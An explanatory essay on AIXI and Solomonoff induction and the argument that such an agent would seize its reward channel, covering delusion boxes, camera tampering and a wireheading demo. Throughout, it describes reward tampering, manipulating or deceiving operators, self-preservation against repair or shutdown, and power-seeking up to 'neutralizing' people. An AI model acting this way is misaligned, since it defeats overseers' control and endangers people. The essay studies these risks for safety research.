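# Would a Solomonoff-induction agent take over its own reward signal?

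## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the reward channel

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent predicts by Solomonoff induction, which weighs every explanation a computer program could express, and it chooses the actions that it expects to bring the largest total reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives from outside.

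A well-known argument holds that a Solomonoff-induction agent would eventually take over its own reward signal. If the agent predicts the world accurately, it can also predict what would happen if someone interfered with the equipment that delivers its reward. Some interference would raise the reward higher than doing the intended task ever could. An agent that maximises reward would therefore interfere, and would then have a reason to stop people from undoing the interference. Whether this follows depends on design details that short versions of the argument leave out: which hypotheses the agent can consider and how much weight each gets, where the boundary between the agent and the world lies, how many future steps the agent counts, and whether it maximises the reward signal at all.

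### Predicting with programs

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, treats a hypothesis about a stream of data as a program that prints the stream. Suppose the data so far are the six bits 010101 and the task is to predict the seventh. Three of the infinitely many candidate programs might look like this, with lengths made up for the example:

| Program | Length | Starting weight | After six bits | Seventh bit |
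|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 7 bits | 1/128 | Out at the second bit | – |
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | Still in | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 for ever | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | Still in | 1 |

A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2 to the minus L, which is the chance of spelling out that program by filling a computer's input with coin flips. A program that prints a wrong bit drops out, and the survivors keep their relative weights. The all-zeros program starts with by far the most weight of the three but survives only the first bit. The other two remain after six bits. The repeating program is six bits shorter than the other, so it weighs 2⁶ = 64 times as much. Considering only these two, the seventh bit is 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent. If it is 1 instead, the repeating program drops out, leaving only the longer one.

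The full calculation runs over all programs. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write the probability of a string z as

$$M(z)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=z*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal Turing machine (UTM), the reference computer that runs the programs, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and z* stands for any output that begins with z. To predict the next bit, one compares M(z0) with M(z1). The starting weights, which make up the universal prior, depend somewhat on the choice of UTM, since a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. The formula combines Ockham's maxim to prefer the simple explanation with Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation that still fits. The mixture also includes worlds with random events, because some of the programs are samplers, which go on reading their input as random bits.

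If the data come from a computable source, the squared errors of Solomonoff induction's predictions, summed over all time, have a finite expected total. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a bound of roughly 0.7 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. The errors must therefore shrink toward zero. This guarantee covers only the quality of predictions on data that actually arrive, and doesn't determine which of the programs consistent with the data so far is producing those predictions.

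### From prediction to action

An agent has to act as well as predict. In each time cycle, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a single number). Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, which the agent reads before acting again. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still describes AIXI's environment as a machine that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures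 in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking of themselves as inside the game.

The hypotheses change shape accordingly. A program no longer prints a fixed stream; it reads the agent's actions and prints percepts in reply, and it may read only the actions up to the present cycle before it has to answer. With that change made, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits AIXI's choice of action in cycle k into one line:

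$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. A complete history lists the actions a, observations o and rewards r from the first cycle to the last one that counts, cycle m. For each such history, the right-hand sum adds up the weights of every program q that, given those actions as input, prints exactly those observations and rewards. This sum is the mixture over environments. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that get the past wrong. These programs never enter the sum because every candidate history begins with what has actually happened so far.

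The expression in square brackets is the agent's objective, the sum of the rewards from now through cycle m. In this simplest version, rewards through cycle m count in full and later ones don't count. Other versions discount rewards the further away they are.

The formula alternates between max and Σ because the agent controls its actions but not its percepts. At each of the agent's turns, the formula takes the best action, and then it takes a weighted average over the percepts that could follow. Chess programs alternate in a similar way, but they assume the opponent will make the move that is worst for the program, whereas AIXI takes an average.

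A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose two programs remain, of 10 and 12 bits, with 4/5 and 1/5 of the weight. Both predict that the left lever gives a reward of 1. The shorter program predicts that the right lever gives 0, and the longer predicts that it gives 4. With one cycle left, the right lever gives 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 4 = 0.8 on average, so AIXI pulls the left one. With two cycles left, pulling left twice gives 2. Pulling right first gives a total of 8 if the longer program is correct, because the agent sees the 4 and pulls right again, and 1 if it is not, because the agent switches to the left lever. The average is 2.4, so AIXI tries the right lever first. It explores without any added incentive to do so, because the later max can use the earlier percept.

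AIXI is optimal on average, but it may do badly in a particular environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Hutter's "heaven and hell" example shows why AIXI can still do badly. In one environment, one first action leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the other to 0 forever. In a second environment, these outcomes are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot do well in both, however clever it is.

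### What the agent knows about its reward

The reward appears in AIXI's one-line formula only as r, half of a percept. The formula doesn't refer to chess, diamonds or a satisfied owner. People who use such an agent hope that r will track something they care about. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the reward process sends to the agent. AIXI maximises the observed reward, and its formula has no term that would register a difference between the two.

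Hutter chose this arrangement deliberately. Agent and environment are nearly symmetric in his set-up except for the reward. He explains the asymmetry by saying that humans will eventually be the environment and want to dictate what is good and what is wrong, which they would do through the reward.

The agent also has to learn from scratch what earns it reward. Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world. His example is a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, which would run its battery flat unless it had a teacher early on. In the account by Genewein and colleagues, the agent starts out knowing neither how the world works nor the rule that determines reward, and each reward gives it only partial information about the task. A designer can tell the agent more, for instance by showing it documents in the first few cycles. But the agent receives these as ordinary observations,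 and they shape its behaviour only through the programs that go on to predict reward well.

AIXI considers programs that turn actions into percepts, which people often loosely describe as simulating the universe. One such program might compute physics from the Big Bang onward, find the robot within it, and output what its camera and reward receiver pick up. Another might skip the universe and use a few regularities that give the same numbers. The mixture weights each program only by whether its output has matched so far and how long its code is. It doesn't separately test whether the program contains people, a task, or a reason why the reward arrives. Any claim about what AIXI "understands" about its reward must therefore be a claim about how much weight different programs have.

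### An agent nobody can run

No computer can execute the formula, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure can determine which programs will keep producing output and which will stop. At best, a computer can converge on the correct action given unlimited time.

AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, limits the search to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. By Hutter's ordering of agents, it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same bounds. Hutter still calls it intractable. Its computation time is of the order t·2ˡ, and 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰¹ for programs of 1,000 bits.

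The Monte Carlo version, MC-AIXI-CTW, can be run on a real computer. It replaces the class of all programs with a much smaller one, context trees, which predict the next bits from the most recent ones. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) sets out its prior, which penalises large trees much as the universal prior penalises long programs. The agent samples possible futures at random instead of computing the full alternation of max and average. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker without being given the rules. This shows that it can learn, but it is weak evidence for or against reward seizure, because a short context tree has hardly any room for a model of the computer the agent runs on, let alone the person who sets the score.

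AIXI is still useful to reason about even though it is an ideal. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but hard to do without when trying to understand complicated cases. AIXI is also completely specified, so disputes about what it would do are in principle mathematical. Work from the past year or so still treats it as an ideal worth studying. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call it a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AIs, and construct a universal agent that directly predicts how much reward each action will lead to, without simulating an environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the theory to agents that predict their own actions as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the far end of a scale, beyond human-level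 AI and superintelligence, but grant that a significant gap separates the theory from how people build AI today.

### The channel and the two ways of cheating it

The AIXI formula takes the reward r as given, but a physical agent needs some mechanism to deliver it. Hutter's robot gets its reward partly from its own condition, such as its battery level, and partly from a teacher. The teacher might watch the robot, form an opinion and press a button, which makes a transmitter send a signal to a receiver, which then stores a number in a register that the agent reads. The reward channel is the whole path from the judge or sensor to the register. All of it is in the same physical world that the robot acts in.

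Reward tampering means raising the reward by acting on the reward channel instead of doing the intended task. Everitt and colleagues define it as inappropriate influence on the reward process and distinguish two ways it can happen. An agent may alter whatever computes the reward, for example by rewriting the code or by sending itself a fake software update that permanently sets the reward to its maximum. Or it may leave the computation alone and corrupt the information that goes in. In the best-known real case, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. Many writers call all of this wireheading.

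Exploiting a badly written score is a different failure from tampering with the reward channel. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes a boat race in which the agent is meant to sail clockwise round a track and gets its reward from tiles marked with arrows. It can collect that reward by stepping back and forth on a single tile. The channel delivers the score exactly as written, but the score is wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming. The remedy for gaming is a more accurate reward function, but that may not help against tampering, because the agent goes around the function or changes it. Preventing tampering requires securing the hardware, the software and the human feedback.

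The line between reward gaming and reward tampering is not always clear. In another of the gridworlds, the agent waters tomatoes, and one cell makes every tomato look watered to an agent standing in it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classifies this as reward gaming. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, it is tampering with the inputs, because the agent has corrupted the information the reward function uses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also asks how the agent is supposed to know that the cell only changes what it sees and isn't a sprinkler that waters everything. This is hard to determine for an agent that receives only observations and a numerical reward.

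Everitt and colleagues also state that tampering becomes an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued for the sake of another, only when the agent is able to tamper and doing so would raise its observed reward. In 2012, Hutter considered whether his AIXI robot would "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system, and answered "likely no", because the resulting death would keep its long-run reward small. He also described the robot manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) wrote that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it.

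## The argument from accurate prediction to reward seizure

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give roughly this argument for expecting AIXI to seize its reward channel. Suppose a computer program, perhaps one that draws random numbers, could simulate our world. AIXI considers every such program, so one of its hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a particular computer. That hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably come to give it most of the weight. If there is a way to take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI will find it and carry it out.

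That paragraph contains six claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject others. Here they are, each with the later section that tests it:

| | Claim | Later section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program could describe how reward really reaches the agent, so the true description is among AIXI's hypotheses. | How the prior and the hypothesis class change the answer |
| 2 | Evidence raises the weight of the true description until it dominates the agent's predictions. | Two explanations of where reward comes from |
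| 3 | The agent compares every possible sequence of actions. | Whether the argument applies to trained AI systems |
| 4 | At least one sequence would give the agent control of its reward channel. | An agent that models the world but not itself |
| 5 | That sequence brings more reward than doing the task. | How the planning horizon changes the answer |
| 6 | The agent does whatever brings the most expected reward, so it carries out that sequence. | Agents that maximise something other than the reward signal |

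### How the steps work

AIXI's hypotheses include the true description if the judge, the keyboard, the cable and the register all follow physical laws that a computer could calculate. Some program then reproduces them, and the mixture contains that program before the agent's first action, so neither a programmer nor the agent has to come up with it. The program may be very long, in which case it starts with very little weight.

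Evidence can quickly outweigh a low prior. Suppose the true program is 100 bits longer than a rival, so the rival starts with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight. Suppose also that the true program predicts every reward with certainty, while the rival gives each of those rewards probability 1/2. Each cycle then halves the ratio of the rival's weight to the true program's. After 100 cycles the weights are equal, and after 120 the true program has about a million times the rival's weight.

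Accurate prediction favors the true hypothesis only over rivals that predict different rewards from the ones the agent actually receives. As long as the operator judges the work well and presses the right key, a program in which reward depends on the quality of the work predicts the same rewards as one in which reward depends on the key pressed. Cohen and colleagues write that the true hypothesis will "likely" dominate, which leaves open the possibility that it won't.

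AIXI differs most from existing planners in its search over actions. A person looking for ways to earn more considers a handful of options and may never think of fraud, whereas AIXI's formula takes a maximum over every action in every future cycle. With ten possible actions and a hundred cycles left, there are 10¹⁰⁰ action sequences, before counting the different ways the agent could react to what it observes. The search therefore includes any plan to capture the reward channel that the agent's actions could carry out.

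The agent can predict the results of tampering with its reward signal even if it has never done so. It scores a plan by running it through its model of the world, and it can use the same knowledge to predict the results of tampering as it uses to predict the results of honest work. Similarly, someone who understands a thermostat can predict that a warm hand on the sensor will turn the heating down. This is why the argument starts from accurate prediction. But tampering would put the agent in a situation it has never been in, and accurate predictions on past data don't guarantee accurate predictions there.

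Whether any sequence of actions would capture the channel depends on the agent's surroundings. A robot with hands might reach the transmitter, but a program that can only put text on a screen would have to persuade or deceive someone who can reach it. Cohen and colleagues leave the existence of such a sequence as a condition of their argument.

Seizing the reward signal has a less one-sided advantage over honest work than short versions of the argument suggest. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent averages 0.8 by doing its task, and that 1,000 cycles remain. Honest work then yields a total reward of 800. A seizure that takes 50 cycles, during which the agent receives no reward, and then yields a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle gives a total of 950. If a failed attempt means no more reward, the agent gains by trying only when its chance of success is above 800/950,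 or about 84 per cent. An agent that already averages 0.99 would lose by trying even if success were certain, because honest work would yield 990. BoMAI, the variant of AIXI that Cohen and colleagues propose, is designed to change this comparison by preventing any action outside a sealed room from raising the reward the agent counts.

Given the earlier steps, the last one follows from the definition of AIXI, which takes the action with the highest expected reward. If seizing the reward signal has the highest expected reward, an AIXI that declined to do so would be miscalculating. Cohen and colleagues therefore call hijacking the reward the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

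They also use the argument to claim that more careful design wouldn't solve the problem. If an agent can overpower its operators, the operators can't make the task the only way to get the reward, however well they specify when to give it. This differs from the cases on the researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of programs that "hacked" their objectives, which a reader could blame entirely on badly written scores.

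### Who said it first

Hutter posted a link to his paper on a mailing list in April 2002, and the next day Wei Dai replied with an early form of the objection. In *Re: decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) pointed out that in Hutter's model the agent's real goals lie in the environment, in whatever process evaluates its decisions and gives out reward. Unless that process is as intelligent as the agent, he argued, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect the reward without achieving anything. He compared this to drug abuse. He thought that assuming a clever enough evaluator only moved the problem elsewhere.

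Dai's version isn't quite the argument that later became standard. It depends on the agent being able to fool its evaluator, and doesn't involve seizing hardware or overpowering people. An evaluator as clever as the agent would meet Dai's objection, but would still be connected to the agent by a cable that the agent might seize. Dai did anticipate one of the main responses, which is to move the evaluation inside the agent and make it about the state of the world, including things the agent will never see.

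Hutter's remarks about threatened teachers and drugs go back to 2003. He thought anything more intelligent than people could manipulate them, so he didn't regard manipulation as a fault of AIXI in particular. He thought that AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly where there were no people to manipulate, but that it would probably resist, as most people resist hard drugs. According to one viewer, he said after a talk in 2010 that he could prove that in some cases, though not all, tampering would not happen.

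The two parts of this answer are in tension, because manipulating the teacher already counts as tampering with the reward process under the definition Everitt and colleagues later gave. Hutter had therefore conceded much of the conclusion while rejecting the rest. The comparison with drugs also applies only narrowly. Hard drugs are a bad choice because they damage the person who takes them, but an agent that fixes its reward at the maximum and keeps charging its battery suffers no such damage unless its designers have linked the tampering to damage.

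Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk, was also raising objections with Hutter in those years, but the record is incomplete. In 2003 he argued publicly that AIXI can't reason about itself and so does badly in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, which is a different argument from this one. In 2012 he wrote that Hutter had realised, after discussions with staff at Yudkowsky's institute, that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its reward button. When a reader wrote to Hutter to check, Hutter replied that he had never said so and that these were mainly open questions. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to unreliable memory, possibly his own. Hutter did put his name to the argument in 2021, when he and two co-authors published the compact version above.

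The argument entered the academic literature with Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). The paper starts from the observation that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that people do not have this goal. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) summarise Dewey's conclusion that agents like AIXI will locate and modify the parts of their environment that produce their rewards, and that an agent that depends on human users for its reward will try to replace them with a mechanism that delivers reward more reliably.

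Dewey's agent needs no hostility towards its users to take over its reward signal. A machine with its output stuck at the maximum is a more reliable source of reward than the users, who get tired, change their minds and mark good work down.

### A photograph taped to the camera

In a 2012 online forum debate, a sceptic said he would change his mind if someone showed him mathematically that AIXI would turn on people. Another participant replied that AIXI's reward depends only on its current input. The participant argued that if this input arrived through wires, and AIXI could order a robot to replace the signal from those wires with one that scores higher, it would.

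The objection was that this argument confuses the options the agent searches over with the function it uses to score them. A maximiser with a given utility function generally won't give a high score to "switch to a different utility function". A theorem prover searches through possible proofs, which don't include "prove an easier theorem" or "stop proving theorems and be happy". On this view, an optimiser would love pleasure only if someone built that in.

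The participant replied that changing the input does not change the utility function. If the input is x and the score is r(x), the agent changes x and keeps r. The participant imagined AIXI with a camera and a score that is high when the camera sees a happy puppy and low otherwise. In a laboratory where AIXI can only follow the puppy or not, it follows the puppy. If it also has a printer and sticky tape, it prints a picture of a happy puppy and tapes it over the lens.

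A made-up example shows how changing x differs from changing r. Suppose r is 1 when a puppy is in view and 0 otherwise, and an honest robot keeps the puppy in view half the time.

| Plan | What the camera sees | Average score by the original r |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the puppy | A puppy, half the time | 0.5 |
| Rewrite r so that walls score 1, then face a wall | A wall | 0 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | A puppy, all the time | 1 |

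The objection is right that an agent that judges plans by its current r has no reason to rewrite r, so it is a mistake to predict that AIXI will give itself an easier goal. But the objection doesn't rule out forging the input to r, as with the photograph. AIXI is even more exposed to forgery than the robot in the example, because it doesn't compute its score from an image. It receives the score as a finished number, so a forger only has to change that number.

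The objector also complained that nobody had stated the argument in terms of Turing machines. The other side had offered only a plausibility argument that AIXI will rewire its inputs if it can and if doing so increases reward. Another participant said that the mathematics contains no option called "change the input wires". That is true of the agent's half of Hutter's model, but the environment's half can be any program, including one that contains a lens, adhesive tape and wires. In such a program, taping over the lens is an ordinary action that affects later percepts. The model does lack a way to represent damage or changes to the agent's own machine, because the environment can't reach the agent's work tape.

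### The delusion box

Two computer scientists had already supplied a formal version the year before. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, split the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the world proper, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. Everything the agent perceives passes through the box. If the inner environment produces the percept oᵉ at time t, the agent receives

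$$o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

where d is a short program that the agent itself supplies. At the start d changes nothing. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment, and the agent chooses both at once.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reward-maximising agent can send the box a program that replaces the reward with 1 and passes the rest of the percept through unaltered. Ring and Orseau note a contrast with human drug use here: the agent keeps its ability to reason and goes on receiving information about the world. (They analyse three other agents too, two of which also use the box.)

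The agent isn't born knowing that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to there being one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Scale everything so that the highest possible value is 1. If the agent programs the box, its value is at least P, because it gets the full reward whenever the box is real and can't do worse than 0 when it isn't. If the agent doesn't, its value is at most

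$$P\,\bar r+(1-P)\cdot 1$$

The second term assumes that in a world without a box, honest work earns the maximum. Using the box is sure to be better once

$$P>P\,\bar r+1-P,\quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that gets nothing from honest work will use the box no later than when it thinks a box more likely than not. The better its honest prospects, the surer it has to be:

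| Average honest reward r̄ | Threshold 1/(2 − r̄) | Gain per step if the box is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

These thresholds are conservative because the derivation assumes that honest work earns full reward where there is no box and that a mistaken attempt to use one earns nothing. If honest work instead yields r̄ whether or not there is a box, and a mistaken attempt still earns nothing, the threshold falls to r̄, which is 0.5 in the middle row. In Ring and Orseau's own set-up, a mistaken attempt need not lose any reward, because the agent can send the box a program and carry on working in the same step. If that program has no effect in worlds without a box, any chance of a real box makes the attempt worthwhile. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will use the box "no later than" the threshold.

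At the other end, r̄ = 1 gives a threshold of 1, which P can't exceed, so an agent that earns the maximum reward honestly has no incentive to cheat. Very generous rewards could take advantage of this, but an agent that gets the maximum reward whatever it does has no incentive to do the task either.

The result depends on some large assumptions, which Ring and Orseau state openly. One is that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs. They don't show how an agent that has only ever done honest work would come to believe in the box, which is the most doubtful step in the argument from accurate prediction. Their derivation takes claim 2 in the table of six as given.

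Tampering also requires no sacrifice and carries no risk in their model. Nothing in the inner environment can access the program in the box, so nobody can detect and remove it. Ring and Orseau remark that the agent has nothing to lose because it can't die. Suppose instead that the agent is certain the box is real, but there is a chance f that someone catches it and cuts off all further reward. Tampering is then worth 1 − f and honest work r̄, so the gain from tampering disappears once f reaches 0.1 if r̄ is 0.9, or 0.5 if r̄ is 0.5. Later in the same work, they allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code, and find that the best reward-maximising agent then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive.

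Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that Ring and Orseau "showed" that some classes of artificial agents will behave like drug addicts. Ring and Orseau more cautiously call their results statements with arguments, not theorems with proofs. The algebra for the reward-maximising agent is sound, and it shows that such an agent will rewrite its reward if it believes strongly enough that it can do so safely. This answers the 2012 objection about missing formalism, but it doesn't settle whether a real agent would ever form that belief.

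### A demonstration with the answer built in

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates reward seizure with a small agent that runs in a web browser. Several relatives of AIXI can move around a grid of tiles, where the agent has to find a tile with a dispenser that gives out reward. To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a blue tile that changes the agent's sensors when the agent steps on it. From then on, every percept carries a reward of around 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle.

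The agent planned six steps ahead. At first it explored normally, looking for the dispenser. When it came within six steps of the blue tile, it stopped searching and went straight there. After that it no longer favored useful actions, since every action brought the same enormous reward.

This demonstration is a good illustration but very weak evidence. Aslanides put the means of tampering into the world as an ordinary tile and gave it a larger payoff than anything the dispenser could offer. The agent headed for the tile before it had ever stood on it, which was possible only because its model already included what the tile would do. It didn't have to work out from ordinary experience that its reward comes through hardware, or discover that the hardware can be altered. The demonstration therefore tests only the planning, and confirms that a planner offered a small reward and a gigantic one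 pursues the gigantic one. Aslanides presents it as an illustration of something true of reward maximisers almost by definition.

### What the agent does afterwards

The agent on the grid did no harm once it had its reward, and several of the critics in 2012 expected the same of AIXI. They argued that a machine that can press its own reward button will just keep pressing it. Every plan that includes holding the button down earns the same maximum reward, so the machine has no reason to build rockets or fight anyone. One critic added that a will to stay alive is hard to engineer and would have to be put in deliberately. Another thought that AIXI would keep pressing until the electricity ran out, because its model doesn't identify the computer in the room as itself.

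The participant who gave the puppy example had opened his case with a scenario that counts against this. Suppose the agent knows that an asteroid is on course to destroy the computer in 2036, which would end its reward. The best plan is then to stop the asteroid, taking over a few factories if necessary, and go back to the button afterwards. He then asked his readers to replace the asteroid with a person who intends to unplug the machine.

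The plans in the example tie only if nothing can ever interrupt the reward. Suppose that an agent is holding its reward at the maximum, counts reward over the next hundred years, and gets nothing once someone repairs the channel. If the chance of a repair is 1 per cent a year, the agent can expect about 63 years of full reward. If it can cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, it can expect about 95. Spare generators, hidden copies and locked doors are therefore worth having as long as the agent gives up less expected reward to get them than the 32 years they add. The agent never has enough protection, because any further cut in the risk adds to the reward it can expect.

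Recent warnings about the danger rest on this reasoning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that an AI in control of its reward mechanism would have an incentive to preserve itself and to acquire power and resources, to keep receiving the maximal reward. They cite a 2022 analysis by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne for the claim that tampering combined with self-preservation is the optimal strategy where it is feasible. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent might secure its position by "neutralizing all intelligent threats to it", by which they mean people.

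But an agent that wants to protect its reward signal wouldn't necessarily turn to violence. In the example above, an attack on everyone who might repair the channel would raise the expected total from 63 years to 95 if it worked. If a failed attack ends the reward for good, the agent does better to stay quiet unless the attack has more than about a 66 per cent chance of success. Another participant in the forum discussion listed a third option besides idleness and killing everyone, which was to build a spaceship and leave for somewhere with sunlight and no people. The best option depends on the resources each would take and how likely it is to work. An agent much more capable than its opponents would have better odds in a fight than one only slightly ahead.

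The critic who expected the electricity to run out had found a more serious difficulty. The agent protects its power cord only if its model connects the cord with the reward, and it can't learn this connection by cutting its own power, because it would then receive no more percepts. It would have to infer the danger from what happens to other machines or from brief power failures that it survives. In 2012 a defender of the argument conceded on the same forum that no one had proved what an AIXI built into the real world would do.

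## Two explanations of where reward comes from

The argument from accurate prediction assumes that evidence will favour the true description of the reward channel. But evidence can favour that description only over hypotheses that predict different rewards, and its most important rival predicts the same rewards while the agent does honest work. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) respond to this problem by arguing that an advanced agent would experiment on its own reward channel rather than wait for decisive evidence, and that the result would give it a reason to seize the channel.

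### The box and the camera

Their example avoids the usual difficulty of measuring success by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number accurately measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

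In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains why the designers don't simply tell the agent to make the world better. The agent is a procedure that turns past actions and observations into the next action, and he has seen no convincing proposal for how to put an English sentence into that procedure so that the agent does what the sentence means. He doesn't claim that this is impossible. Until someone manages it, information about the goal has to reach the agent through some physical system, and the camera represents all such systems.

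After some experience, the agent has two good explanations of its rewards:

- **μ-dist**, the distal hypothesis: reward equals the number on the box.
- **μ-prox**, the proximal hypothesis: reward equals the number the camera sees.

The box is distant from the agent's computation and the camera is close to it. Cohen takes the terms from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in philosophy about what makes a thought refer to a distant object when only nearby signals from the object reach the thinker. He notes that one could imagine others, such as one on which reward equals the number that travels down a wire after the program has read the image. Two are enough to show the difficulty:

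| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | μ-dist predicts | μ-prox predicts | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The world improves | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A paper marked "1" covers the lens | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Until something comes between the box and the camera, every row looks like the first two. The effect on the agent's beliefs follows from the rule for updating them:

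$$\frac{w(\mu^{\text{prox}}\mid\text{history})}{w(\mu^{\text{dist}}\mid\text{history})}=\frac{w(\mu^{\text{prox}})}{w(\mu^{\text{dist}})}\times\prod_{t}\frac{\mu^{\text{prox}}(r_t)}{\mu^{\text{dist}}(r_t)}$$

Here w is the weight of a hypothesis and μ(r) is the probability it assigned to the reward that arrived. When both hypotheses predict the same rewards, every factor in the product is 1, so if μ-dist starts with eight times the weight of μ-prox, it still has eight times the weight after a million cycles. A true hypothesis can overcome a 100-bit handicap in 100 cycles if its rival's predictions are random, but it cannot reduce the handicap if its rival also predicts every reward correctly.

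Cohen thinks earlier arguments about AI risk were wrong to treat it as obvious that a reward maximiser would see its reward as a signal to capture, because its experience supports the designers' reading equally well.

### A piece of paper

The agent could carry out the experiment in the third row of the table itself. It writes a 1 on a piece of paper, holds the paper in front of the camera and receives a reward of 1, although the box shows 0.6. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent's past rewards have then not always matched the box, and it turns to maximising the number that its camera sees.

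Anyone who knows the wiring can predict this result, because the software that delivers the reward reads only the camera image. The experiment can therefore refute μ-dist but never μ-prox. This explains why Cohen and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that the agent may conclude that what pleased its designers was the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that". The designers meant the box, but they can convey this only by sending more signals.

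One trial wouldn't quite rule out μ-dist for AIXI, because AIXI's mixture also contains every patched version of the hypothesis. For example, "Reward equals the number on the box, except in cycle 5,000, when it was 1" is consistent with the trial's result. Such a patch lowers the hypothesis's prior weight, since it takes about 12 bits just to name the cycle, and each repetition of the trial at an unpredictable time requires another patch. A handful of trials should be enough unless μ-dist started with far more weight than its rival.

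The agent has the same reason to hold up the paper as AIXI has to try an unfamiliar lever. If μ-prox is true, the agent would do much better by keeping a 1 in front of the camera for ever. It loses little reward by briefly interrupting its work, compared with what it could gain by finding out, though how little depends on how far ahead it plans.

An agent that is unable to run the test may still tamper. Cohen considers an agent that knows it will never see another reward and therefore can't find out which hypothesis is right. He concludes that it should maximise the weighted average of the two. Suppose the weights are equal, the box shows 0.4, and hard work would raise it to 0.9:

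| Plan | Reward if μ-dist is true | Reward if μ-prox is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put up the paper and do nothing else | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Work, and leave the camera alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Work, and put up the paper too | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |

The combined plan is better if the agent gives μ-prox any weight above zero, as long as the paper doesn't interfere with the work. So in this example, the agent can act on μ-prox without believing it.

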